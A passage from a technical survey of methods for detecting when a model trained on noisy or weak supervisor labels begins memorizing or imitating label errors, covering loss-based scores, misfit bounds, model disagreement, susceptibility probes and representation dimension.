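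In some of the exploratory runs, every wrong label was the next digit, so a mislabelled 3 was always labelled "4". Baygorrea and Gomes call this pair-flip noise and applied it to 10% to 40% of the MNIST labels. The student became confident so quickly that complexity usually peaked in the first epoch. On Fashion-MNIST, which has photographs of clothes instead of digits, it peaked in the first or second epoch.

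| Rule | Points lost, MNIST | Points lost, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Last epoch | 18.2 | 20.1 |
| Peak of complexity | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Label Wave, no averaging | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 held-out weak labels | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Label Wave coped well, but nothing in an image shows which 3s are labelled "4", so the student still has to memorize these errors.

The same runs show how the memorized fraction can mislead. With 40% of labels flipped, it was already 0.21 after one epoch. However, the student was predicting the next digit about as often for correctly labelled images, so it had learned a general habit instead of particular mistakes. Baygorrea and Gomes correct for this by working out $M_{\text{chance}}$, the fraction expected if the student's answers had nothing to do with which images were mislabelled:

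$$\kappa = \frac{M - M_{\text{chance}}}{1 - M_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here *M* is the memorized fraction. With *M* = 0.210 and $M_{\text{chance}}$ = 0.194, κ is only 0.02. The correction separates memorization from imitation when the student's habit depends only on the true class. It would not correct for a habit that depends on more than the class, such as calling a wolf a dog when it is on a lawn. Like the memorized fraction, it requires ground truth.

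### Finding the wrong labels one by one

A trainer can try to identify wrong labels and remove them instead of deciding when to stop. Baygorrea and Gomes compared several scores for this by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The simplest score, each example's loss on its weak label, was the best. When the loss was averaged over the first ten epochs, its AUC was 0.98 to 1.00 at every error rate from 20% to 80%. When it was averaged over 50 epochs, the AUC fell to 0.72 at the 80% error rate, because the student had memorized many of the wrong labels and their loss had become small. Scores that ignore the label were weaker. How often a prediction changed over 50 epochs had an AUC of 0.93 with 20% of labels wrong and 0.66 with 80% wrong. Complexity had an AUC of 0.71 at the lower error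 rate and 0.40 at the higher, which is worse than guessing.

These errors were symmetric noise. Song and colleagues found that the losses of right and wrong labels overlapped far more when the wrong labels for a class all named the same other class, or when the errors were real mislabelings of food photographs. The student fits such labels sooner, so there is less time to detect them by their loss.

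Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, look for a trace that remains after memorization. Their method computes the gradient *g* that each training example would produce, then keeps only its pattern:

$$q = \frac{|g|}{\lVert g \rVert_1}$$

Each entry of *q* is one weight's share of the total change that the example would cause. Once the student has fitted a wrong label, the gradient becomes small, but its pattern still combines the features of, say, a cat with the label "dog". The method averages the patterns for each label and finds the other class whose average is most similar to the example's pattern. It then recomputes the example's pattern with that class as the label. If the new pattern fits its class better than the old one fitted the original label, the method flags the example. The share of flagged examples estimates the error rate.

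Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images with human labels, 39.4% of which were wrong in the sample they checked.

| Measure | After 2 epochs | After 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the loss | 0.980 | 0.757 |
| AUC of the gradient pattern | 0.992 | 0.965 |
| Error rate estimated from disagreement with labels | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| Error rate estimated from gradient patterns | 38.8% | 28.9% |

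After two epochs, the share of labels the student disagreed with almost exactly matched the true error rate. Such an estimate might supply the error rate that Prestopping requires, but it is accurate only if taken at the right moment in training. On a dataset of 101 kinds of food with 39.8% of labels wrong, the gradient method's estimate after two epochs was about 53%, because the student hadn't yet learned many of the right labels. A trainer using the estimate to decide when to stop would therefore already need to know when to stop.

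The gradient method is more useful for repairing a student that has trained too long. When Li and colleagues removed the flagged CIFAR-10 images and retrained from the original starting point, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 89.1%. Removing the same number of images at random made little difference. They did not compare retraining with stopping the first run early. The method was also worse at detecting plausible mistakes. On CIFAR-100, it caught 54% of the human errors that confused unrelated classes but only 28% of those that confused similar ones, such as two kinds of tree.

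### Language models and short training runs

Most of these results come from image networks trained for dozens or hundreds of epochs. Yuan and colleagues' only text experiment used a three-layer network on news articles. Language models typically start with extensive pretraining and then train on a new dataset for one to three epochs, which changes what the signals can show.

In the first epoch, each new batch contains examples the student hasn't seen. If the trainer records the loss on each batch before updating the weights, as is usual, this loss measures how well the student predicts new weak labels, much like the loss on a held-out set, but without requiring any data to be set aside. Memorizing earlier examples doesn't lower it unless the new ones are near-copies, but imitating the supervisor's errors does. From the second epoch on, the student has seen the examples before, so memorizing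 them can lower the training loss. The gap between the training loss and the loss on held-out weak labels then roughly indicates how much the student has memorized, but not whether those labels are wrong.

In a short run, Label Wave has to count changed predictions more than once per epoch. A three-epoch run allows only two comparisons between successive epochs, and two counts cannot show a fall followed by a rise. The algorithm allows the trainer to count every few hundred steps instead, and Yuan and colleagues also computed the count on subsets of as few as 250 examples. But trainers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each weight update, towards the end of a run. Smaller updates change fewer predictions, so the count could keep falling for that reason alone. Label Wave lost only 0.3 points when Baygorrea and Gomes used such a schedule, but their students peaked in the first few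 of 200 epochs, when the learning rate had probably hardly changed. In a short run, the turning point may come while the learning rate is falling fast.

It is also unclear how many wrong labels a language model memorizes in so short a time. Li and colleagues trained two language models on yes-or-no and three-way questions about sentences, with 40% symmetric noise. After one epoch, the models had not yet fitted the wrong labels, and the gradient method estimated an error rate of 40% to 47%. After 20 epochs, the models had fitted them in most runs, and the estimate was usually between 1% and 12%. The patterns were also less revealing than in images. Across nine text experiments, the average AUC after training was 0.72, still well above the 0.53 to 0.58 of the other scores that need only the final model.

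Language models can memorize text faster than this. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) trained models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. They gave each model 12 to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a training example and counted the passage as memorized if the model reproduced the next 20 exactly. Memorization rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before the models did best on held-out text.

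Their warning signal is an *n-gram score*, the share of four-, five- and six-token sequences in the true continuation that also appear, in any order, in the model's output. One epoch before the model memorized a passage, that passage usually had a higher score than passages the model never memorized. Slack and Al Moubayed therefore stop training when the average score passes 20%. For the largest model, this reduced the share of copied passages from 25.7% to 11.6%, but left task performance about 8% below the best achieved.

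That trade can make sense when the training text is private or under copyright. But stopping on this score is a poor way to find the turning point under a weak supervisor, because it stops models that are still improving at the task. A wrong "yes" is too short to contain a four-token sequence, so the score can't detect that a model has memorized it. The score might be more relevant when the weak labels are long answers, but it would also rise when the model copies correct answers word for word.

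If short training leaves little time to memorize individual labels, the greater concern is that the student will learn to imitate its supervisor's errors. The large reward models of Burns and colleagues got worse within a single epoch. A student's predictions may change as it learns a rule behind its supervisor's errors, but these changes would look the same as ordinary progress in Label Wave's count of changed predictions.

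## Agreement between models and with the supervisor

A trainer needs no ground truth to measure how often the student agrees with its supervisor on held-out examples. This agreement rate equals accuracy on held-out weak labels, which Toner and Storkey's rule maximizes. Other researchers instead treat disagreement with a weak supervisor as a sign that the student has improved on it.

### The same agreement at two accuracies

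Take a yes-or-no task on which the supervisor is right for a share *p* of inputs. Let the student agree with a share *c* of the supervisor's correct labels and a share *w* of its wrong ones. With only two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong label must be right, so

$$\text{agreement} = pc + (1-p)w, \qquad \text{accuracy} = pc + (1-p)(1-w)$$

Two invented students show how little agreement reveals about accuracy.

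| Student | *p* | *c* | *w* | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 82% | 90% |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 82% | 74% |

Knowing the supervisor's accuracy only slightly narrows the range of possible student accuracies. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time and the student agrees with it 82% of the time, the student's accuracy could still be anywhere from 62% to 98%. Unlabelled inputs are provably not enough to determine where in such a range a student's accuracy lies.

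Accuracy minus agreement is (1 − *p*)(1 − 2*w*), so a student's accuracy exceeds its agreement only if it copies fewer than half of its supervisor's mistakes. Agreement on correct labels can contribute at most *p*, so any agreement above *p* must come from shared mistakes. Student B's supervisor is wrong on 30% of inputs, and B's agreement is 12 points above *p*, so B must copy at least 40% of the mistakes, and it actually copies 63%.

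As a student learns the task and imitates its supervisor, *c* and *w* both rise. Accuracy peaks when the loss from *w* begins to outweigh the gain from *c*. With *p* = 0.8, a four-point rise in *w* cancels a one-point rise in *c*. Agreement keeps rising through the accuracy peak because it increases with both *c* and *w*.

Burns and colleagues measured student-supervisor agreement on test inputs in all three of their tasks. Under ordinary training, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably exceeded the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some of the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mostly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the cases where the loss worked best, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. On a yes-or-no task, this means the student copied fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. This happened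 in only a few cases, which suggests that students usually copied at least half.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the weak labels and trained without early stopping. The trend was strongest on inputs where the supervisor was wrong, and it also appeared when the researchers measured agreement by cross-entropy instead of by matching answers. The researchers suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors when it trains on limited data. If so, lower agreement is a good sign when it comes with a larger student, although a student that has failed to learn the task also has low agreement.

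### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it. Their theorem covers tasks where the answer is a number and error is the average squared distance from the truth. They call the student's error on the supervisor's labels the *misfit*, and show that

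$$\text{error of student} \;\le\; \text{error of supervisor} - \text{misfit}$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

The proof treats each possible way of answering as a point in space. Training adjusts only how the student combines its fixed pretrained features. The answers the student can reach form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set. Training finds the point in this set closest to the supervisor. If the truth is also in the set, the lines from the trained student to the supervisor and to the truth must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving toward the truth. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. When the student trains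 an unrestricted linear layer, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, and the improvement equals the misfit.

This requires that the student can represent the truth exactly, that the answers it can reach form a convex set, and that it finds the best fit to an unlimited supply of weak labels. A second theorem keeps the convexity requirement and relaxes the other two, but it adds error terms. One grows with the square root of the smallest error the student could reach with ground truth. If that error is 0.01, the term is about 0.1 times an unknown constant, so the term may be as large as the supervisor's entire error in the example above. Another term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

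In tests on artificial data, the student's improvement over its supervisor was almost equal to the misfit. Charikar and colleagues also trained a 12-layer model to predict molecular properties from the labels of two-layer models. For one property, they compared eight supervisors by subtracting the misfit from each supervisor's true error. The supervisor with the lowest result, 0.90, also produced the best student, but that student's true error was 1.07. For all eight supervisors, the student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the simple bound allows, so the error terms mattered. The comparison also requires ground truth to measure each supervisor's true error.

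When the researchers swapped the roles so that the better model was the supervisor, the misfit matched how much accuracy the student *lost*. The roles also reversed when both models had too little pretraining data, because the larger model then learned worse features than the smaller one. So you can't tell from misfit alone whether the student is better or worse than its supervisor, and a trainer has to already know which model has the better features for the task.

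#### Extensions to classification

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to classifiers. It uses the KL divergence to measure misfit. This is a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it depends on the order of the two. Ordinary training puts the weak label first and the student's prediction second, but the bound requires the reverse, so it doesn't describe a student trained in the usual way. The bound also still requires a convex set, which a standard classifier's predictions don't form. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore have the student average the outputs of many final layers, about 100 in some experiments, and prove that the resulting error term shrinks to zero as the number of layers grows.

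Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the requirements that the set be convex and contain the truth. For squared error, their result is

$$E_{\text{student}} \;\le\; E_{\text{supervisor}} - \text{misfit} + 2\sqrt{E_{\text{student}}}\,\sqrt{D}$$

where *E* is the true error and all quantities are averages over repeated training of both models. *D* is the squared distance between the student and its "posterior mean" supervisor, which is the average of all the supervisors that could have led to this student. If the student matches that average, *D* is zero and the improvement is equal to the misfit. A trainer generally can't compute the average, although the predictions of several supervisors can approximate it. The student's true error also appears on both sides of the inequality.

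Xu and colleagues fully work out the case of a very large student that learns from a linear supervisor with a mild penalty on large weights. As the student grows, *D* goes to zero and the misfit approaches *B*(1 − γ), where *B* is the variance of the supervisor's weights and γ is the ratio of weak labels to those weights. With half as many labels as weights, the student's error is *B*/2 lower than the supervisor's. This advantage disappears as the number of labels approaches the number of weights, much as it does in Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear model.

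#### Why misfit does not show when to stop

The first two bounds apply only to a student that has finished training and reached the best available fit to the weak labels. Xu and colleagues' inequality also applies to checkpoints from earlier in training, but its last term, which the trainer can't measure, may then be large.

Ignoring that term leads to absurd choices. The supervisor's error is the same for every checkpoint in a run, so choosing by the bound would always select the checkpoint with the largest misfit, which will often be the untrained student. If the supervisor's answers have an average square of 1 and its error is 0.1, a student that always answers zero has a misfit of 1, and the simple bound would put its error below −0.9.

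Choosing the smallest misfit instead means maximizing agreement with held-out weak labels, which is the ordinary rule. To find the turning point between these extremes, a trainer would need to know how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the supervisor's mistakes and how much from the student's.

### Disagreement between two students

Another approach is to train two students and compare them. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image networks with the same architecture and settings, then measured how often the two disagreed on new, unlabelled images. The disagreement rate was close to the networks' test error. Nakkiran and Bansal had already reported this for networks trained on separate data, but Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly holds even when both networks train on the same examples. The table gives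 their averages for 18-layer networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Difference between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The match is surprising because two networks that each have 34% error could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 68% of the images. Disagreement also tracked the small differences in test error that came from changing the width, depth or batch size. When both networks trained on the same data, the test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement.

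Jiang and colleagues explain this by *calibration*, which means that probabilities match how often the answers are right. Suppose we train very many networks and take all the images that 80% of them label "cat" and 20% label "dog". Two networks picked at random disagree on such an image with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the group is calibrated, 80% of these images show cats and 20% show dogs. Since 20% of the networks are wrong on each cat image and 80% are wrong on each dog image, the average error is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The same calculation works for any other split of the votes, so disagreement and error match overall, though not necessarily on any particular image.

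In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), Kirsch and Gal showed that this disagreement is the error the group predicts for itself from how its votes split. They also found that groups of networks become less calibrated as their members disagree more, even on inputs like those in training, so the estimate is least reliable where errors are likely to be common. Checking the calibration on a new dataset requires labels, which makes the method circular. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

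#### When students share a supervisor

On a yes-or-no task, two students disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If each has an error *e* and both are wrong on a share *s* of inputs, then

$$\text{disagreement} = 2e - 2s$$

The rate at which two students disagree equals their error rate *e* only if they share exactly half of their mistakes. Training on the same faulty labels is likely to change that fraction. Suppose two students each have an error of 20% early in training, with 10% in common, so they disagree on 20% of inputs. Both then learn to imitate more of their supervisor's mistakes. Their error rises to 25%, but 20% is now in common, so disagreement falls to 10%. A trainer who used disagreement to estimate error would conclude that the students' error had halved.

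The method is better suited to random errors. When two students memorize such errors, the effects on new inputs probably depend partly on chance details of each run, so the students would disagree more. But Jiang and colleagues compared networks that had nearly or completely fitted their training labels, not checkpoints from runs with a weak supervisor, so their results don't show how well disagreement would locate the turning point.

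In tests with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, pretrained networks often came closer to the equality than networks trained from scratch, even on a style of image they hadn't trained on. This happened even though pretrained students start with the same features, which might be expected to make them too similar. The equality still failed badly for some pairs of styles, such as when networks trained on photographs were tested on sketches.

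### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Using two different models instead of two copies of one might seem to solve the problem of shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this is becoming less effective. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers measured how much their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

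$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

On a yes-or-no task, two models that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they agree on 91% instead, κ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer, and on questions with more than two options it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Observed agreement needs no ground truth, but chance agreement does, because it depends on how much probability each model gives to the correct answers.

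Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. The study can't show why the trend occurs, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

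A second experiment measured how similar the supervisor and student were *before* weak-to-strong training, whereas misfit measures their disagreement afterwards. Four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters labelled data for three students with 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes had been less similar to the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 when the researchers controlled for the initial difference in accuracy between the two models, so that difference may explain most of the apparent effect.

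They also looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on ground truth got right. The weakly trained students got 71.9% of these right. Because the questions were yes-or-no, they copied the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%. On questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on ground truth got wrong, the weakly trained students were right 42.2% of the time. Some agreement with the supervisor therefore reflects useful knowledge that the student would otherwise lack. A stopping rule that penalized all agreement would discard this knowledge too.

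### Random labels as a probe

A trainer can also add known mistakes and measure how readily the student fits them, instead of comparing models. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) trained one copy of an image network on correct labels and another on labels with 50% noise. They then trained each copy on a single photograph of a deer labelled "cat". The copy trained on correct labels took 99 steps to predict "cat", while the copy trained on noisy labels took two.

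Their measure, *susceptibility*, is a faster version of this test. The trainer takes one batch of inputs and gives them random labels. After each epoch, a copy of the student takes a single training step on this batch, and the trainer records how far the loss on the batch falls. The copy is then thrown away, so the test doesn't affect the student. Susceptibility is the average fall so far:

$$\zeta(t) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\Big[\tilde L(W_\tau) - \tilde L(\tilde W_{\tau+1})\Big]$$

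Here $\tilde L$ is the loss on the random batch, $W_\tau$ are the student's weights after epoch τ, and $\tilde W_{\tau+1}$ are the copy's weights after its one step. On CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, susceptibility correlated at 0.88 with the share of wrong training labels that various networks had fitted.

A network that gives every input the same answer may also resist random labels, so low susceptibility alone isn't enough to identify a good student. Forouzesh and colleagues therefore combine susceptibility with accuracy on the training labels. They split the networks into four groups at the average of each measure and compared the groups' true accuracy.

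| Training accuracy | Susceptibility | CIFAR-10, 50% label noise | CIFAR-10, human errors | Clothing photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 76.0% | 87.2% | 61.8% |
| High | High | 70.6% | 85.4% | 57.9% |
| Low | Low | 52.5% | 77.9% | 51.3% |
| Low | High | 58.2% | 78.5% | 51.4% |

The group with high training accuracy and low susceptibility was the best on every dataset. In the first column, selecting networks by their actual fit to the correct and wrong labels, which requires ground truth, raised the average only to 77.9%. To predict true accuracy equally well, a held-out set of weak labels had to be about ten times as large as the one first tried.

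These comparisons are between many networks and training settings, which is easier than finding the best moment in one run. For a single network, Forouzesh and colleagues suggest keeping the checkpoint just before susceptibility rises sharply. In one of their examples, this rise coincided with the start of memorization. In another, susceptibility never rose sharply, so the last checkpoint was the right choice. However, susceptibility is averaged over the whole run, which makes a late rise hard to see. If the loss falls by 0.1 in each of the first 20 tests and by 0.5 in the next, susceptibility only increases from 0.10 to 0.12. It helps to watch the individual values too, although these shrink when the learning rate does.

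*RATT* (2021), by Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, also uses inputs with random labels, but the student trains on them along with the rest of the data. The trainer knows which labels are random and can check how many of them the student has fitted. Forouzesh and colleagues summarize the result as a guarantee that a student has a low error on new examples if it fits the clean labels well and the random ones poorly. Jiang and colleagues point out that the guarantee requires careful early stopping and no longer limits the error once the student has fitted all the training labels.

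In the simplest case, with two classes, about half of the random labels are correct by chance, and a student that has learned the task perfectly and memorized nothing matches only that half. If it matches 85% of the random labels and still gets all the correctly labelled examples right, it must have memorized 70% of the wrong ones. The trainer can therefore calculate the memorized fraction without ground truth, but has to add wrong labels to the training set.

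That fraction applies to the random labels. It carries over to the supervisor's mistakes only if they are equally hard to fit, which they should be when the noise is symmetric. But a student can learn predictable mistakes while still ignoring the random labels. The guarantee doesn't help here because the trainer would have to treat the supervisor's labels as clean, so a low error would mean only that the student predicts those labels well.

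Susceptibility has the same limitation in principle. It did well on human errors, which is encouraging because those errors depend on the input, but only about 9% of the labels in that CIFAR-10 test were wrong. For the clothing photographs, nobody knew which training labels were wrong, so the researchers could measure the accuracy of the networks they selected but not how many mistakes those networks had memorized or imitated.

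## Changes in the network's internal representations

Loss, changing predictions and agreement all come from the student's final answers. A trainer can also look at the layers that lead up to those answers. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, one per unit, called the layer's *representation* of the input. A layer with 512 units represents each photograph as a point in a 512-dimensional space, and training moves these points.

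The points rarely fill the whole space. Photographs that differ only in brightness and camera angle, for instance, might all lie near a curved two-dimensional sheet. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels* that changes in the dimension of the surface the points lie near reveal when a network starts to fit wrong labels.

### Measuring dimension from distances

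Pick a point and count its neighbors within a certain distance. If the points lie along a line, doubling the distance doubles the count. On a flat sheet it quadruples the count, and in a solid block it multiplies it by eight. If there are $V_1$ neighbors within distance $r_1$ and $V_2$ within $r_2$, the dimension is therefore

$$D = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

*Local intrinsic dimensionality*, or LID, is the same idea for very small distances. If *F*(*r*) is the probability that another example lies within distance *r* of the point, LID is the limit of $rF'(r)/F(r)$ as *r* shrinks to zero. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the *k* nearest neighbors, the largest of which is $r_{\max}$:

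$$\widehat{\text{LID}} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_{\max}}\right)^{-1}$$

Four neighbors at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give an estimated dimension of 1.7, while distances of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 5.8. Neighbors at similar distances suggest a high dimension because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. Multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the estimate, so it doesn't rise just because a layer's outputs grow.

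Ma and colleagues apply the formula to the second-to-last layer. They use each example's 20 nearest neighbors within a random batch of 128 examples and average the results over ten batches. The calculation adds 1–2% to the training time and uses no labels, not even the supervisor's.

### The fall and rise of dimension

When all the labels were correct, the dimension fell during training and then leveled off. With 40% symmetric noise, it fell less far and then rose again, while accuracy on new images rose and then fell. Ma and colleagues saw this on four image datasets, with networks of 5 to 44 layers.

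Ma and colleagues suggest an explanation for the rise in dimension. The point representing a horse labeled "frog" starts out among the other horses. As the network fits the label, the point moves toward the frogs, but it differs from them in ways that they don't differ from each other, so the neighborhood spreads in extra directions. Ma and colleagues add that the dimension should also eventually rise if a network overfits correct labels, so a rise doesn't prove that any labels are wrong. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) associates the rise with poorly regularized networks, so a trainer who regularizes strongly may never see one.

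To find the turn, the method compares each epoch's dimension with those of the last few epochs. If it exceeds their mean by more than two standard deviations, the method restores the previous epoch's checkpoint. Triggering this rule takes a larger rise after a steep decline than on a flat curve. If the last five values were 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10, the next must exceed 14.8. If they were 10.2, 10.0, 9.9, 10.0 and 9.9, then 10.3 is enough. On a flat curve with normally distributed noise, this threshold gives a false alarm about once every 44 epochs, and more often if the trainer estimates the mean and standard deviation from only a few epochs.

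A false alarm costs little in the original method because training doesn't stop. It continues on a mixture of the weak label *y* and the network's own answer ŷ:

$$y^* = \alpha y + (1-\alpha)\hat y, \qquad \alpha = \exp\left(-\frac{i}{T}\cdot\frac{\widehat{\text{LID}}_i}{\widehat{\text{LID}}_{\min}}\right)$$

Here *i* is the current epoch, *T* is the total number of epochs, and $\widehat{\text{LID}}_{\min}$ is the lowest earlier value. Halfway through training, the weak label has a weight of 0.61 if the dimension equals its earlier minimum and 0.47 if it is 50% higher. Like the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, this method works only if the network's early answers are mostly right.

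The table gives accuracy at the end of training with 60% of labels wrong.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Method of Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45.5% | 94.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 38.5% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.0% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.1% | 42.3% |

These gains combine the effects of returning to an earlier checkpoint and using the mixed labels. They don't show how close the detected turn came to the best checkpoint, which is what matters for a stopping rule. All the errors were symmetric noise, and Ma and colleagues leave class-dependent errors as an open question. Later work has used the measure for other purposes, such as helping to identify individual wrong labels (*CoLafier*, 2024).

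### Where a network stores wrong labels

Ma and colleagues measured a layer near the output. Researchers disagree about whether memorization happens mainly in the last layers. If it does, that is a natural place to look for it, and a trainer might be able to undo the damage by resetting only those layers.

In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-100 after shuffling half of the labels. They measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes in each layer, grouping the mislabeled images first by true class and then by assigned label. When the network was most accurate on new images, the later layers separated the mislabeled images well by true class and hardly at all by assigned label. Once the network had memorized the wrong labels, the last few layers separated those images by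 assigned label and no longer separated them well by true class, while the early layers had barely changed.

They then reset the fully trained network's layers, one at a time, to their weights from an earlier epoch. Resetting only the last convolutional layer produced a network more than 90% as accurate as the best early-stopped one. But someone still has to choose which epoch to go back to, so the timing problem remains.

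Stephenson and colleagues also measured a dimension, but theirs fell for the mislabeled images during memorization. This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' result, because Stephenson and colleagues measured the dimension of whole groups of images with the same given label, which shrinks as the network pulls each group together. LID, which Ma and colleagues measured, describes the surroundings of single points and ignores labels. The two dimensions can move in opposite directions, so a trainer who plans to monitor dimension has to specify which one.

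Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, reached a similar conclusion about later layers with a different method. They trained an 18-layer network on faulty CIFAR-10 labels for various numbers of epochs and froze it up to a chosen layer. They then reinitialized the layers after it, trained those on correct labels, and measured accuracy. The later the chosen layer, the fewer epochs of training on faulty labels it took for accuracy to peak, and the more accuracy fell afterwards. The test somewhat favors the early layers, because freezing only those meant retraining most of the network on correct labels, which could hide some of the damage.

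Bai and colleagues stop training different parts of the network at different times. They train the whole network for 25 epochs and then freeze the early layers. Next they reinitialize the last block and train it for 7 epochs, then do the same with the final layer for 5. Compared with ordinary early stopping, this raised accuracy from 70.8% to 75.9% with 50% symmetric noise, and from 74.7% to 77.1% with 40% input-dependent errors. They set all three stopping times in advance, and the method provides no signal for choosing them.

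Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found no special role for the last layers. They trained three image networks, including a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models), with 10% of labels wrong, and ran several tests:

- They measured each layer's gradients. The wrong labels contributed about as much as all the correct ones together, although they were outnumbered nine to one, and pulled in nearly the opposite direction. No layer stood out.
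- They reset single layers to earlier epochs, as Stephenson and colleagues had done. During training, the networks had fitted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels by epoch 30. Yet resetting one of the final layers to a point before then left most of the memorized labels in place.
- They reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained it on correctly labeled images only. For most layers, the network went back to predicting nearly all the wrong labels, even though the retrained layer had never seen them. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to produce them.
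- They switched off neurons one by one until the prediction for an image changed. This took about 5 neurons on average for a memorized wrong label and 16 for a correct one. The neurons were scattered over many layers.

The conflict is partly about what counts as undoing memorization. Stephenson and colleagues emphasize accuracy on new images, while Maini and colleagues check whether the network still gives the wrong labels on its training images. The experiments also differ in the share of wrong labels (half versus a tenth), the number of classes and the length of training. Maini and colleagues found that which layers mattered most depended on the network and the task, so both results may be right in their own settings.

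The dispute over where a network stores wrong labels matters less for detecting the turning point than for removing those labels. The output of the second-to-last layer depends on every layer before it, so its dimension can rise no matter where the wrong labels are stored. To make them removable, Maini and colleagues assigned a few neurons to each training example and activated them only when the network trained on that example, while keeping the rest of the network always active. Switching off all the assigned neurons after training cut the share of wrong CIFAR-10 labels that the network reproduced from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised accuracy on new images from 79.3% to 82.7%. The trainer doesn't need to know which labels are wrong. However, the procedure also made the network forget roughly 9% of the correct labels in its training set, many of them for unusual or ambiguous images.

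### Correct classes inside a network that answers wrongly

If memorization leaves part of a network intact, that part may still distinguish the true classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with *probes*, simple classifiers that take one layer's representation as input. They trained image networks until most had fitted nearly all of their faulty labels. For each class, their main probe finds the directions that account for 99% of the spread among training examples with that weak label. It assigns a new example to the class whose directions lie at the smallest angle to that example.

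In one test, 80% of the MNIST examples had labels drawn at random from all ten digits, so about 72% of the labels were wrong. The network classified about a third of new images correctly, but a probe on one of its later layers classified more than 80% correctly. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were about 25% and 75%. In all but one of the networks whose training data still had some correct labels, a probe on at least one layer was more accurate than the network's own output. The exception was an 18-layer residual network at the lowest noise level.

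It may seem odd that a probe built from wrong labels can recover the right classes. The reason is the same majority that helps a student early in training. In the MNIST test, 28% of the images labeled "3" really are threes, and each other digit makes up only 8%. Suppose a layer still groups images by what they show, and let $\mu_j$ be the average representation of digit *j*. The average for all images *labeled* *j* is then

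$$0.28\,\mu_j + 0.08\sum_{i \neq j}\mu_i = 0.20\,\mu_j + 0.08\sum_{i}\mu_i$$

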